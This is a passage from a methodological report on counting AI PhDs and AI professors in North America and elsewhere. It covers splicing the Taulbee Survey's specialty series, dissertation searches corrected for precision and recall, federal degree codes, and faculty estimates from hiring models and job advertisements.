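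On the wider version, AI doctorates rose from 201 to 255 in a single year. Part of the increase came from an 11% rise in all PhDs with a known specialty, because the survey counted more PhDs and departments classified more of them. If AI's share had stayed at 14.9%, there would have been 223 AI doctorates. The other 32 came from the rise in AI's share to 17.0%.

Relabelling is the most likely reason for that rise. The share rose two percentage points in the year the list changed and was still 17.6% three years later. But if each graduate's specialty were a random draw, a difference this large would occur about one time in eight even if the underlying share hadn't changed.

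It is also unclear where the extra theses came from. If vision had moved out of "Graphics/Human Interfaces", that group should have shrunk, but it had 150 PhDs in 2006–07 and its two successors, graphics/visualization and human-computer interaction, had 177 between them a year later. The new information schools may have hidden a loss by adding graduates in human-computer interaction. Some of the extra theses may also have come from "Other/Unknown", which shrank by 45. Other fields also changed size when the list changed. Operating systems and networks lost 103 PhDs that year, and the new security heading started with 62.

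The best way to splice two series is to find a year in which both definitions apply and compare the counts. CRA published each year's PhDs under only one list, so a splice here needs an assumption. The simplest is that AI's true share of PhDs with a known specialty did not change between 2006–07 and 2007–08. The ratio of the two shares then converts the old count into the new one:

- For AI plus robotics/vision, the ratio is 17.0 / 14.9 = 1.14, so the 201 doctorates of 2006–07 become 230.
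- For AI alone, the ratio is 12.8 / 14.9 = 0.86, so they become 173.

The table compares growth over the following four years with and without the splice.

| Series | 2006–07 | 2010–11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI/Robotics, then AI alone, no splice | 201 | 193 | −4% |
| AI alone, spliced | 173 | 193 | +11% |
| AI/Robotics, then AI plus robotics/vision, no splice | 201 | 253 | +26% |
| AI plus robotics/vision, spliced | 230 | 253 | +10% |

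Without a splice, AI appears to have shrunk or grown by a quarter, depending on which headings are counted. Splicing the series gives growth of about 2.5% a year in both versions. They agree partly because both rely on the same assumption about 2007–08, but a user of the spliced series can estimate growth over these years without first deciding whether vision belongs in AI.

Without a splice, the wider series appears to gain 52 doctorates, but 29 of them come from relabelling. The remaining 23 still overstate the growth, because departments gave a specialty for 76% of their PhDs in 2006–07 and 81% in 2010–11. Some of the new AI doctorates would therefore have been unclassified earlier. Dividing the unclassified PhDs proportionally among the specialties in both years lowers the spliced growth from 10% to 4%, or about 1% a year.

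Ignoring the break distorts the growth rate more in a shorter series. A false jump of 14% adds about 3.4 percentage points to the annual growth rate over four years, but only about 0.8 points over sixteen.

### After machine learning joined the heading

Bizot counts 1,476 PhDs in AI and machine learning for the seven years to 2017–18. That is 211 a year, 18% more than the average of 179 in the previous four years. Both figures leave out graduates of unknown gender. AI's share of PhDs with a known specialty rose from 12.9% to 14.4%.

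The shares are more reliable than the counts, because Bizot's totals are inconsistent. Of 12,968 PhDs, 3,328 had no known specialty, which should leave 9,640, but the table of specialties by gender contains 10,274. If that table is too large by the same proportion in every specialty, the true AI average was nearer 198 a year, and the increase was 11%. Bizot's table of specialties by residency and ethnicity has 9,595 PhDs and gives AI a 14.1% share, so the discrepancy hardly affects the share.

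Some of the rise in AI's share may come from the category's new name, which includes machine learning. A department that had listed theses on learning theory under "Theory and Algorithms" might well choose the AI heading once it mentioned machine learning. Theory's share fell from 8.1% to 6.4%, about as much as AI's rose, but this is weak evidence that theses moved between the two categories, because networks also lost two points and few of those theses can have been about machine learning. Unless AI's share would otherwise have fallen, the new name added no more than about 1.5 points to its average over the seven years. It could have added more in the later years if CRA introduced it late in the period.

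The increase to 28% by 2022–23 is far too large for that. AI's share roughly doubled in the eight years from the middle of Bizot's period, growing nearly 9% a year, before allowing for any increase in the total number of PhDs. Robotics/vision was still a separate heading in 2022–23 and had become the fifth most common specialty, so an AI share that included it would be even higher.

A splice raises the growth rate measured from 2006–07. The 28% covers AI and machine learning but not robotics or vision, so the starting point should be the spliced share for AI alone, 12.8%, not the 14.9% that included robotics. From there, AI's share grew 5.0% a year over sixteen years, compared with 4.0% without the splice.

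Departments can also change how they use a heading without changing its name. As machine learning spread into vision, language, biology and databases, more theses could reasonably go under either AI or the area of application. If departments increasingly chose AI, its share would have grown even without a change in what students worked on. The single-choice tables also don't distinguish a thesis that uses machine learning to manage a database from one with no machine learning, if both are listed under databases.

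CRA's 2025 report separates primary from secondary specialties, which should show some of this overlap. A series that continues the older counts should use only the primary specialty, since the earlier tables give each graduate just one. Adding graduates with AI as a secondary specialty would create another break in the series, larger than the one in 2007–08 if many graduates combine AI with another specialty.

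## Counting AI dissertations and degrees directly

Researchers can count AI doctorates without the Taulbee Survey by using four kinds of record: dissertation databases, the federal census of doctorates, universities' degree returns and academic genealogies (records of who supervised whose thesis). These sources differ in who decides what counts as AI.

| Record | Who chooses the field | AI separable from | Main omissions |
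|---|---|---|---|
| ProQuest dissertation database | The author of the thesis | Any year, using keywords | Theses missing from the database or with unusual wording |
| Survey of Earned Doctorates (SED) | The graduate | 2021 | AI theses written for degrees in computer science or other fields |
| Federal degree returns | The university | 2014 or earlier | AI students in general computer science programs |
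| Genealogies | Whoever compiles the tree | Any year | People who left research or had advisers outside AI |

### Searching for AI theses

ProQuest Dissertations & Theses has records from 1861 to the present and covers universities in 88 countries, according to a library guide from APSU, a university in Tennessee. Authors choose the subject categories for their own work. In 2019–20, ProQuest asked them to pick the one that best described it and let them add one or two secondary categories.

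Clarivate's *PQDT Advanced Search Field Tags*, a guide to searching these records, explains that a subject search covers any category attached to a thesis. The search therefore also returns theses for which the subject was only a second or third choice, and it misses the few theses that have no category.

Subject categories are a poor guide to which dissertations were about AI in the early decades. In 1986, Duvvuru Sriram's Carnegie Mellon thesis on knowledge-based structural design was classified under civil engineering. Kim Boyer's Purdue thesis on robot vision was classified under electrical engineering, and Hui Olivia Chang's Northwestern thesis on natural language processing under linguistics. The computer science category also included plenty of work that wasn't AI.

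A keyword search can find theses in any category, but only if the author used the expected words. The University of Edinburgh's department of AI kept a list of its own PhD theses. Two from 1991 are *Delicate Nets, Faint Recollections*, on network memories, and *Using Middle-Out Reasoning to Guide Inductive Theorem Proving*. A title search for "artificial intelligence" would find neither.

### From search results to an estimate

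Anyone counting AI dissertations needs a written rule for what qualifies as AI before they start searching. For example, they need to decide whether a thesis qualifies if it applies an existing neural network to medical images, or only if it improves the network. They then choose categories and keywords that fit the rule, retrieve the records for each year, and remove master's theses and duplicates. Duplicates are common when they add up the results of several searches, since one thesis can match all of them.

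*Change in Doctoral Dissertation Topics in Forest Resources from U.S. Universities* started with 11,530 ProQuest records from 56 universities, covering 1978 to 2017, and kept the 7,742 (67%) that met its selection criteria. It then used a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words they share, to sort those theses into twenty topics. The study did not count AI theses, but a similar method could divide them into subfields without depending on the categories that authors chose.

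Two numbers correct the search results. Precision is the share of retrieved theses that really are about AI, which the searcher can estimate by reading a random sample. Recall is the share of all AI theses that the search found. Then:

estimated AI theses = theses retrieved × precision / recall

In an example with invented numbers, a search for one year returns 260 doctoral records, or 240 after removing duplicates. The searcher reads 100 of these at random and judges 75 to be about AI, so precision is 0.75. The search also returned 50 of 80 theses already known to be about AI, so recall is 0.625. The estimated number of AI dissertations that year is 240 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 288.

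With samples this small, chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 235 to 350, and most of the uncertainty comes from recall. Reading all 240 records would narrow the range only slightly, so finding more known AI theses would be a better use of the time.

Precision and recall also need separate estimates for different periods, since a rise in recall would otherwise look like growth in the field. Recall may rise because authors have settled on the search terms, or because recent records include abstracts while older ones have only titles.

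### Genealogies as a check on recall

The known theses have to come from a source other than the search itself. This could be a department's own list, like Edinburgh's, or a genealogy such as the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of advisers and students that also covers computer science. Someone could start with the founders of the early AI laboratories, list their doctoral students, then list those students' students, and so on. ProQuest records can help, because Clarivate lets users search them by adviser.

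A genealogy is less useful as a count by itself. An AI professor may supervise a thesis on computer graphics, and an AI thesis may have an adviser in statistics who isn't in any AI family tree. Graduates who stayed in universities are probably easier to trace than those who left research, so the tree is likely to be most complete for people with successful academic careers.

If a genealogy mostly contains students of well-known AI professors, their theses probably use standard AI vocabulary, which makes them easier for a keyword search to find. Measured recall will then be too high and the estimate too low. A sample that includes theses from engineering and psychology departments would be a fairer test.

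### The years without Taulbee specialties

A dissertation count would be most valuable for the gap in the Taulbee Survey's specialty data, which ended in 1993–94. An early list of AI theses, *Selected AI-Related Dissertations Assembled* (1988), came from a computer search of Dissertation Abstracts International, the predecessor of the ProQuest database. The compilers chose theses by title and abstract and printed each one's author, university, title and subject category.

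Such lists are a good source of known theses for testing recall, but counting their entries wouldn't give a reliable annual total. The compilers were making a reading list, so they had little reason to define AI strictly. Searches of this kind picked up David Ungar's 1986 Berkeley thesis on the programming language Smalltalk and a thesis on young children's pretend play. Anyone using the lists would have to check each entry and estimate how many theses the compilers had missed.

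A cruder method is to take the number of computing doctorates and assume a share for AI. The National Academies' *Trend Tables, 1983–1993* give annual SED counts for the United States. These counts are fairly complete because the survey's staff used public records to fill in the field of anyone who didn't respond, according to the National Science Foundation's notes to the 1995 data. The table below applies three assumed shares. The 15% figure is close to the share of Taulbee PhDs with a known specialty that were in AI and robotics in 2006–07, and the other two are for comparison.

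| Year | Computing doctorates in the SED | AI at 10% | AI at 15% | AI at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 29 | 43 | 57 |
| 1986 | 399 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 1989 | 612 | 61 | 92 | 122 |
| 1993 | 878 | 88 | 132 | 176 |

If AI's share stayed constant between 1983 and 1993, AI doctorates grew by 11.9% a year, whatever that share was. But AI's popularity rose and fell during the 1980s with that of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. If AI's share doubled from 10% to 20% over the period, AI doctorates grew by nearly 20% a year. If it halved from 20% to 10%, they grew by only 4.4%. Checking just a few hundred dissertations by hand at each end of the period would rule out much of this range.

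### AI in the federal census of doctorates

The SED can't settle the question for those years because it had no code for AI. *Specialty Field Codes for the Survey of Earned Doctorates, 1994–95* has only two codes under computing, one for computer science and one for information science and systems. Computer engineering was under engineering, and "computing theory and practice" was under mathematics.

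The survey kept its list of fields short for decades, partly because the list had to fit on two pages of a paper questionnaire. NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates Field of Study Taxonomy Changes in 2021* (2022) describes how the agency replaced the old list of 334 fields with a much longer one based on the Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP), the federal system of codes for degree subjects. Enough people earned doctorates in AI for the field to get its own line in the published tables, which usually required at least 50 doctorates.

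AI counts from the SED therefore start in 2021. The next year, NCSES added 37 more codes for emerging fields, and data mining and machine learning became a separate field. The counts below come from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*.

| Year | AI | Data mining and machine learning | Both | AI alone, % of computer and information sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
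| 2021 | 167 | – | – | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 205 | 259 | 464 | 9.4 |
| 2023 | 211 | 234 | 445 | 9.2 |
| 2024 | 295 | 220 | 515 | 11.4 |

A series that adds machine learning as soon as it appears would jump from 167 to 464 in a single year, with nearly all of the increase coming from the new field. From 2022 to 2024, AI alone grew by 44%, but AI and machine learning together grew by 11%. Some graduates may have started to call their field AI instead of machine learning, so the combined figure is a safer measure of growth.

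The machine learning line is also easy to overlook, because NCSES's *SED field of doctorate taxonomy, by SED-CIP series/codes* puts AI under computer and information sciences but data mining and machine learning under interdisciplinary sciences. Counting only the computing section of the table would miss 220 doctorates in 2024.

Even the combined figure is probably too low. Graduates report the field of their degree and the field of their dissertation research separately in the survey, and the published counts use the degree field. A graduate who wrote a thesis on neural networks for a PhD in computer science can correctly give "computer science" as the degree field, and will then not be counted under AI.

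The Taulbee Survey gives a rough idea of how many AI theses the SED's AI category misses. In 2022–23, departments in the survey classified 28% of their PhDs with a known specialty under AI and machine learning. The same share of the SED's 2,296 computer and information science doctorates for 2023 would be about 640, three times the 211 listed under AI.

Researchers can get a more accurate count if they obtain a licence for the survey's restricted data, which includes up to two dissertation fields for each graduate. Comparisons between years before and after 2021 are more reliable if they count only the first field, because the new form made interdisciplinary work easier to report. NCSES reports that the number of graduates with interdisciplinary dissertation fields rose by 3,981 in 2021, although the total number of doctorates fell by almost 3,000.

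The change of codes also affects the computing total. Computing had 2,982 doctorates in 2024 under the older grouping, used in NCSES's *Postgraduation commitment of research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field of doctorate* so that users can compare recent years with older ones, and 2,595 under the newer grouping. The older grouping gives 903 for 1994, so growth over the thirty years was 4.1% a year. Comparing 903 with 2,595 would wrongly lower that to 3.6%.

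The longer series isn't exact either. Since 2021, graduates have been able to choose "electrical engineering and computer science" as a single field, and 213 did so in 2024. On the old form they would have had to pick one or the other, and NCSES can't tell which they would have picked.

### University degree codes

Universities report every degree they award to the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), with a CIP code for each. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), every institution in the federal student aid programs has to take part, so IPEDS is more complete than the Taulbee Survey, whose response rate for American institutions has averaged 73% over the past 25 years.

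AI has its own CIP code, 11.0102. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, dates the code to 2016, but a list of codes from NC State (2014) already included it, with the label "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". Very few universities use it. Most give their AI graduates the general code for computer and information sciences, because students who specialise in AI are usually in a computer science program. If universities open more separate AI programs, the number of degrees under 11.0102 could rise quickly with no change in what students study.

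Stanford HAI avoided this problem by counting whole groups of majors that a January 2025 White House report judged relevant to AI. The "AI software" group includes AI, computer programming, and computational and applied mathematics. It produced about 6,030 doctorates in the United States in 2024. The "AI hardware" group, which includes electrical engineering, industrial engineering and condensed matter physics, produced another 9,550.

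The table compares these figures with narrower counts.

| What counts | Doctorates | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree field of AI | 295 | 2024 | NCSES |
| PhDs in the Taulbee Survey's AI specialty with a known job in academia, government or industry, US and Canada | 442 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Degree field of AI, or data mining and machine learning | 515 | 2024 | NCSES |
| All computer and information sciences | 2,595 | 2024 | NCSES |
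| All computing, broadly defined | over 3,900 | 2023 | National Academies |
| "AI software" majors | 6,030 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| "AI software" and "AI hardware" majors | 15,580 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |

The 6,030 figure is nearly fourteen times the Taulbee figure of 442. Part of the gap comes from missing departments, since only about half of the units invited to recent Taulbee surveys supplied data on their PhDs. Doubling 442 to include them gives about 900, still less than a sixth of 6,030. The rest comes mostly from how broadly the "AI software" group is defined. The group has over 50% more doctorates than the whole of computing under the National Academies' broad definition, so a large part of it must be people in other subjects. With the hardware group added, the total is more than a quarter of all US research doctorates.

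The broad figures may help estimate how many people have the training to move into AI work, but they don't measure AI research effort. To measure that, it is better to start with computing doctorates and estimate the share whose theses were on AI. Applying the Taulbee share of 28% to the SED's 2,595 gives about 730, and applying it to the National Academies' 3,900 gives about 1,090. The doubled Taulbee count falls between the two. All three estimates depend on how Taulbee departments classify their graduates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. But a figure between 700 and 1,100 for 2024 is much more plausible than 295 or 6,030.

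### AI theses in other departments

That range leaves out most AI theses from outside computing. Electrical engineers work on computer vision, speech recognition and robotics, and statisticians develop learning methods. Some linguists build language-processing systems, and some cognitive psychologists build computer models of thought.

No published SED table gives the number of AI theses in these fields, but larger fields can affect the count more. In 2024, NCSES counted 2,022 doctorates in electrical and computer engineering, 641 in statistics, 220 in linguistics, 118 in behavioral and cognitive sciences, and 99 in cognitive psychology and psycholinguistics. If 1% of the theses in each field were on AI, electrical and computer engineering would add about 20 to the count and linguistics about two.

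For example, if 10% of the theses in electrical and computer engineering and in statistics were on AI, and 20% in the three smaller fields, they would add about 350 AI doctorates, 200 of them from electrical and computer engineering. A few of these would already be in the Taulbee Survey, which covers computer engineering departments. Anyone with limited time to check theses by hand should therefore start with engineering.

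Leaving engineering out has a larger effect on the early years. In 1983 there were 600 doctorates in electrical and computer engineering, according to the National Academies, and only 286 in computing. By 2024 computing had more. If 15% of computing theses and 5% of electrical and computer engineering theses were on AI in both years, a count of computing alone would show AI doctorates growing by 5.5% a year, compared with 4.8% when engineering is included. The true shares have surely changed since 1983, but leaving engineering out probably makes growth look faster than it was.

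### Doctorates from other countries

The Taulbee Survey and the federal records cover only North America. For other countries, the OECD compiles counts of doctorates in information and communication technologies, a category that includes computer science, software and networks but doesn't separate AI. Stanford HAI reports these figures for fifteen countries.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
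| United States | 2,759 | 2,874 |
| United Kingdom | 1,156 | 1,218 |
| Germany | 1,008 | 1,004 |
| France | 733 | 830 |
| South Korea | 617 | 585 |
| Australia | 425 | 483 |
| Brazil | 374 | 419 |
| Canada | 309 | 324 |
| Spain | 247 | 289 |
| Mexico | 144 | 254 |
| Italy | 194 | 248 |
| Switzerland | 142 | 187 |
| Finland | 140 | 152 |
| Netherlands | 122 | 146 |
| Sweden | 120 | 146 |

The United States and Canada awarded 35% of the 9,159 doctorates in the table for 2023. The nine European countries awarded 4,220, nearly 50% more than the United States. Britain, Germany and France together awarded more than the United States. A count limited to North America therefore misses most of the world's new computing PhDs, and it misses even more than the OECD data shows, because that data does not include China and India.

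Their absence matters more for AI than for most subjects because so much AI research now comes from China. If doctorates there have grown faster than in North America, even an accurate American series will understate the growth of world research effort. The table suggests the same may be true of other countries. Between 2022 and 2023, doctorates rose by 4% in the United States and by 10% in the other fourteen countries combined, though one year is too short to establish a trend.

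AI's share may also differ between countries, so applying the American 28% to all of them would be risky. ProQuest can help where universities deposit their theses, but searches in English will miss many theses written in other languages. Counting Chinese theses would require Chinese keywords, a Chinese database and separate estimates of precision and recall.

The OECD counts graduates in the country where they earned the degree, whatever their nationality. The American figures therefore include a student from India who earns a doctorate from Illinois and immediately returns home, but not someone who earns a doctorate in Edinburgh and then becomes a professor in Pittsburgh. A count of professors in the United States would include only the second person.

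## Counting the professors who work on AI

The Taulbee Survey gives no direct count of AI professors. CRA asks each department how many professors it has at each rank, but asks about research areas only for new PhDs. Its faculty tables for 2006–07 cover rank, type of department, gender, ethnicity and departures. The full list of tables in its 2025 report includes specialties for doctorates but not for faculty. When the specialty question came back in the 1990s, Andrews described it as covering areas of PhD study. CRA has probably never published faculty counts by research area, unless one of the earliest reports included them.

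Anyone counting AI professors has to either estimate AI's share of the total faculty or identify them one by one.

### Faculty totals

| Year | Departments or units covered | All faculty | Tenure-track faculty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 129 computer science departments | 2,550 | – | Gries and Marsh |
| 2007–08 | Computer science and computer engineering | 5,907 | 4,390 | CRA |
| 2024–25 | Plus information | 6,683 | 4,220 | Stanford HAI |
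| 2025 | Same | 7,478 | 4,791 | CRA |

Tenure-track faculty, who hold permanent posts or posts that can become permanent, are the most reliable group to track over time because the other categories have been loosely defined. For example, two tables for 2007–08 in the same CRA report list 353 and 729 teaching faculty, but their totals for tenure-track faculty differ by less than 1%.

Even the tenure-track totals are a poor measure of growth. The reported total fell by 4% between 2007–08 and 2024–25, but the response rate also fell, from 79% to 50%, so the number of professors almost certainly rose. The older figures have similar problems. The 1989–90 total was 123 higher than the previous year's, but Gries and Marsh reported 204 hires and 161 losses, a net gain of only 43. The other 80 may have come from departments that were new to the survey.

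Stanford HAI warns that its 2024–25 figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier editions of the AI Index, because CRA changed its methodology. It doesn't say what changed. With the 2025 survey, CRA issued a guide that formally defined each faculty role for the first time. Until then, departments decided for themselves who was a "researcher" and who was a "teaching professor". The guide creates a break between the last two rows of the table, but it probably doesn't explain Stanford HAI's warning. The 2025 survey has a much higher total than the 2024–25 figures, so those figures probably come from the previous year's survey.

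Those two rows show tenure-track faculty growing by 13.5% in a year. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, a chapter of the 2025 report, points the other way. It follows 89 units that reported faculty every year from 2020 to 2025, and in that group all three tenure-track ranks shrank in 2025, for a combined fall of about 4.7%. Since 2020 the group's tenure-track faculty have grown from 2,955 to 3,318, or 2.3% a year. The fixed group is much the better evidence on growth. (The same chapter has a total of 5,556 faculty for 2025, but that covers only the 110 units in its table of hiring plans.)

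Forecasts can't replace a count of professors either. In projections published by Stanford HAI, departments expected tenure-track numbers to rise by 7% between 2024–25 and 2025–26. Departments have sometimes forecast more accurately. Zweben found that actual growth in 2008 was fairly close to their predictions.

### Using AI's share of new PhDs

The quickest way to estimate the number of AI professors is to multiply the number of tenure-track professors by AI's share of new PhDs with a known specialty. This works for any year in which the survey has both figures. In 2007–08, AI's share was 12.8%, or 17.0% with robotics and vision, which gives 560 or 750 AI professors. The estimate for 2024–25 is about 1,180, using the most recent share, 28% in 2022–23.

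The later estimate is too high. A professor hired in 1995 may still be in post thirty years later, so AI's share of professors depends on what departments hired for over several decades. A simple model of the delay is:

F(t) = (1 − h) × F(t − 1) + h × P(t)

Here F is AI's share of professors, P is AI's share of new PhDs, and h is the fraction of posts that go to newcomers each year. The model assumes that departments hire from each specialty in proportion to its PhDs, that AI professors leave at the same rate as others, and that the total number of posts is constant.

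A value of about 5% for h fits the survey. Departments filled 202 tenure-track posts in 2006–07, or 4.6% of their tenure-track faculty. In 2025 they filled 360, or 7.5%, but CRA found that about a third of new assistant professors had come from another school. Most of those were presumably professors or instructors already, and leaving them out lowers the figure to about 5%.

Suppose AI's share of both professors and new PhDs was 14.4% in 2014–15, the middle of the seven years that Bizot pooled, and that its share of new PhDs then rose steadily to 28% in 2022–23 and stayed there. With h at 5%, AI's share of professors would reach only 17.1% in 2022–23 and 18.2%, or about 770 professors, in 2024–25. That is over 400 fewer professors than the quick estimate. With h at 10%, the share in 2024–25 would be 20.9%, or about 880 professors.

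If AI's share of PhDs stayed at 28% and h at 5%, half of the gap would remain after 13 years. Likewise, a collapse in AI doctorates would hardly affect the number of AI professors for a decade.

The quick estimate is less misleading for 2007–08, because AI's share of PhDs was fairly steady in the surrounding years. It would still be wrong if AI's share had been very different in the 1980s, when many of that period's professors were finishing their doctorates.

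Professors also change subjects. The model would not count someone with a doctorate in databases who now works mainly on machine learning. Departures to companies would bias the count upward if AI professors leave more often than their colleagues.

### Sorting professors by where they publish

A count based on publications can include professors who have changed subjects. The best-known example is CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selective conferences. It matches a list of professors to a database of papers and assigns each conference to a research area. Users can select the AI conferences and a range of years to see how many professors in each department published at those conferences.

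The publication records go back decades, but the list of professors covers only those who currently hold a post. A search for papers from the 1990s therefore misses people who published then but have since retired, died or left for a company. A historical series built this way would undercount the early years and exaggerate growth. An accurate series would need an archived list of professors for each year.

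The count also depends on which conferences are classed as AI. CSRankings puts computer vision under AI and robotics elsewhere, whereas the Taulbee Survey has combined robotics and vision since 2007–08. The two sources would therefore give different figures for AI's size even if they covered the same people.

The rule for counting a professor makes an even bigger difference. Take an invented department with 40 tenure-track professors:

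| Group | Professors | Share of each one's papers at AI conferences | Professors with a PhD in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and language | 5 | 90% | 4 |
| Vision and robotics | 4 | 60% | 2 |
| Databases and security, using machine learning | 6 | 25% | 0 |
| Theory, with an occasional AI paper | 3 | 10% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 22 | 0% | 1 |

The number of AI professors ranges from 5 to 18:

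| Rule | AI professors | Share of the department |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the machine learning and language group | 5 | 13% |
| Has a PhD in AI | 7 | 18% |
| Counts in proportion to papers at AI conferences | 8.7 | 22% |
| Publishes mostly at AI conferences | 9 | 23% |
| AI's 28% share of new PhDs, applied to the department | 11.2 | 28% |
| Has published at least one paper at an AI conference | 18 | 45% |

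These rules can also give different growth rates. Suppose the department had the same 40 people ten years earlier, but those in databases, security and theory had not yet published at AI conferences. Under the one-paper rule, the number of AI professors doubles from 9 to 18. The proportional count rises by 26%, from 6.9 to 8.7, and the number who publish mostly at AI conferences doesn't change.

The proportional count is the best of these for measuring effort over time, because a professor who spends a quarter of their research time on AI should count a quarter as much as one who works only on AI. Papers measure time imperfectly, since a theorist may need a year to write one paper while a large machine learning group produces ten. But the one-paper rule is much worse. It gives a casual collaborator the same weight as a specialist, and as AI conferences accept more papers, it will count a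 growing share of the faculty as AI professors.

### Matching faculty rosters to research topics

Researchers can also build their own roster of professors and work out each one's subject from publication titles, abstracts or stated interests. This takes more work than using a list of conferences, but it lets them find AI research in medical or engineering journals. If the roster includes the year each professor was hired, they can tell whether AI's share grew because departments hired specialists or because existing staff changed subjects.

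To study gender inequality, *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, 2016) assembled hiring and publication records for 2,659 tenure-track professors in 205 PhD-granting departments in North America. The same kind of data could be sorted by topic, but its coverage would need checking first. The roster has an average of 13 professors per department, compared with about 24 in the Taulbee Survey for 2007–08. Some professors may be missing because the study needed both a hiring record and a publication record for each person. If AI professors are easier or harder to match to these records than others, their share of the roster will be wrong.

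*Diversity dilemmas* (Kalhor, 2023) sorts professors who advise graduate students in leading North American computer science programs by subfield. The largest group was "computing methodologies", ahead of theory and computer systems organization. Kalhor attributes its size to the growing importance of AI, which belongs to that category. But in the standard classification of computing research, the category also includes computer graphics, simulation and parallel computing. The result is consistent with a large number of AI professors but can't be used to count them, and leading programs may not be typical of the rest.

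### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements are a closer guide to the future faculty than AI's share of PhDs, because they show which areas departments want to hire in. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has analysed advertisements for tenure-track posts in computer science every year since the 2015 hiring season. In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2024), he sorted the topics in each advertisement into 16 areas, one of which combines AI, data mining and machine learning.

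In the first of these analyses, Wills reported that the areas in greatest demand were big data, security, and systems and networking. By 2024 AI was the largest area, with 21% of posts, followed by security with 18%. The figures for 2026 come from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, published by the careers website Academic Jobs, which is a weaker source than the analyses themselves.

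| Posts starting in | Institutions advertising | Tenure-track posts | Share in AI, data mining and machine learning | AI posts implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 223 | – | – | – | Wills |
| 2016 | 267 | – | – | – | Wills |
| 2020 | 394 | – | – | – | CRA |
| 2023 | 437 | Close to 1,000 | 18% | About 180 | Wills; Wills |
| 2024 | 423 | 865 | 21% | About 180 | Wills |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | About 170 | Academic Jobs |

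AI's share of advertised faculty posts rose from 18% to 29% between 2023 and 2026, but the number of AI posts hardly changed. The share rose because departments advertised fewer posts in other subjects.

The result also depends on how broadly AI is defined. Academic Jobs describes nearly half of the 2026 posts as AI-related, compared with the 29% in the AI area. For 2024, adding data science and databases to the AI area raises its share from 21% to 34%.

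Many advertisements list several areas for one post. Texas A&M University's *Assist/Assoc Professor of Computer Science & Engineering* (2026) offered three posts and named seven areas of interest, including embodied AI, data mining, natural language processing and robotics. All three count as AI posts if naming any AI area is enough. Dividing the posts equally among the seven areas gives 1.3 AI posts if embodied AI, data mining and natural language processing count as AI, and 0.4 if only embodied AI does. The university also said it would consider other areas, so it could have filled all three posts without hiring anyone in AI.

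Wills's data cover colleges without doctoral programs as well as research universities. AI's share was highest at universities that award PhDs, especially private ones, so 21% is probably too low for the departments in the Taulbee Survey.

Job advertisements can be used to update an estimate of how many professors work on AI, though not to produce one on their own. In the model above, the AI share of advertised posts can replace AI's share of new PhDs from 2023 onwards. Starting from 17.1% in 2022–23, with h at 5%, AI's share of professors rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point by 2024–25, to about 730 people. If the share of posts in 2025 was halfway between those of 2024 and 2026, AI would reach 18.3% of professors in 2026, a rise of 1.2 percentage points after four years of strong demand.

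### From advertisements to hires

Wills cautions that the number of searches in an area doesn't necessarily match the number of hires. According to Zweben, about one in four open tenure-track posts went unfilled in the hiring cycle covered by the 2007–08 Taulbee Survey, and about one in three in each of the two previous cycles.

CRA's figures for 2006–07 show that departments tried to fill 294 tenure-track posts and filled 202. The 24 highest-ranked computer science departments in the United States failed to fill 19 of 46 posts, while American departments outside the top 36 failed to fill only a quarter of theirs. Canadian departments failed to fill 15 of 30.

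The overall rate was much the same in 2025, when departments tried to fill 477 tenure-track posts and filled 360. CRA also asked why posts of all kinds had stayed empty. In 45 of the 98 answers, candidates had turned down the offers, and in 21 the department had not found anyone who met its goals. In another 15, the search was still going on, so some of the empty posts may have been filled later.

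At a 75% success rate, the 180 or so AI posts advertised for 2024 would lead to about 135 hires. If a third of those hired moved from other schools, about 90 would be new to the faculty, before subtracting anyone who retired or left. This calculation assumes that AI searches succeed as often as others. CRA doesn't report success rates by area, and AI candidates may well have more offers. If half of the AI searches failed, there would be only 90 hires and about 60 newcomers.

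Failed searches cause another error when someone adds up advertisements over several years. A department that can't fill a post often advertises it again, so the same vacancy appears in two annual counts. If one search in four fails and departments always try again, there will be a third more advertisements than hires.

### AI posts outside computing

Some AI hiring in 2026 was in departments that neither CRA nor Wills covers. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reported at least five searches across at least eight Harvard science departments, including two in statistics and AI and one in the life sciences and AI. *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives* (McIlwain, 2026) described 26 appointments that a computing institute at Penn State made jointly with other parts of the university. *Universities Are on an AI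 Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) found rapidly growing demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, in an otherwise bleak market for humanities scholars.

It is debatable how much of this belongs in a measure of AI research effort. A statistician who develops learning methods clearly belongs. But the Harvard searches were for people who would apply AI to their own subjects, and an ecologist who uses an image classifier to count trees is doing ecology rather than AI research. Philosophers of AI would belong in a count of everyone who studies AI, but not in a count of the people who build it.

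Universities also have an incentive to use the AI label. After Harvard paused faculty hiring in 2025, its dean of science proposed searches with a theme as a way to get new posts approved, and told department chairs that this was the "only opportunity to actually get FTEs in the door" that year. A department in that position might advertise a job as AI-related that it would once have advertised as statistics or biology. Counts based on job titles would then rise faster than the amount of AI research.

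A professor with a joint appointment is also easy to count twice, once in an AI institute and once in the home department. Recording the fraction of the post held in each would avoid this.

### How the estimates compare

| Method | Year | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track faculty × AI's share of new PhDs | 2007–08 | 560 professors, or 750 with robotics and vision | Assumes a steady AI share for decades |
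| Same | 2024–25 | 1,180 professors | Ignores the delay between PhDs and faculty |
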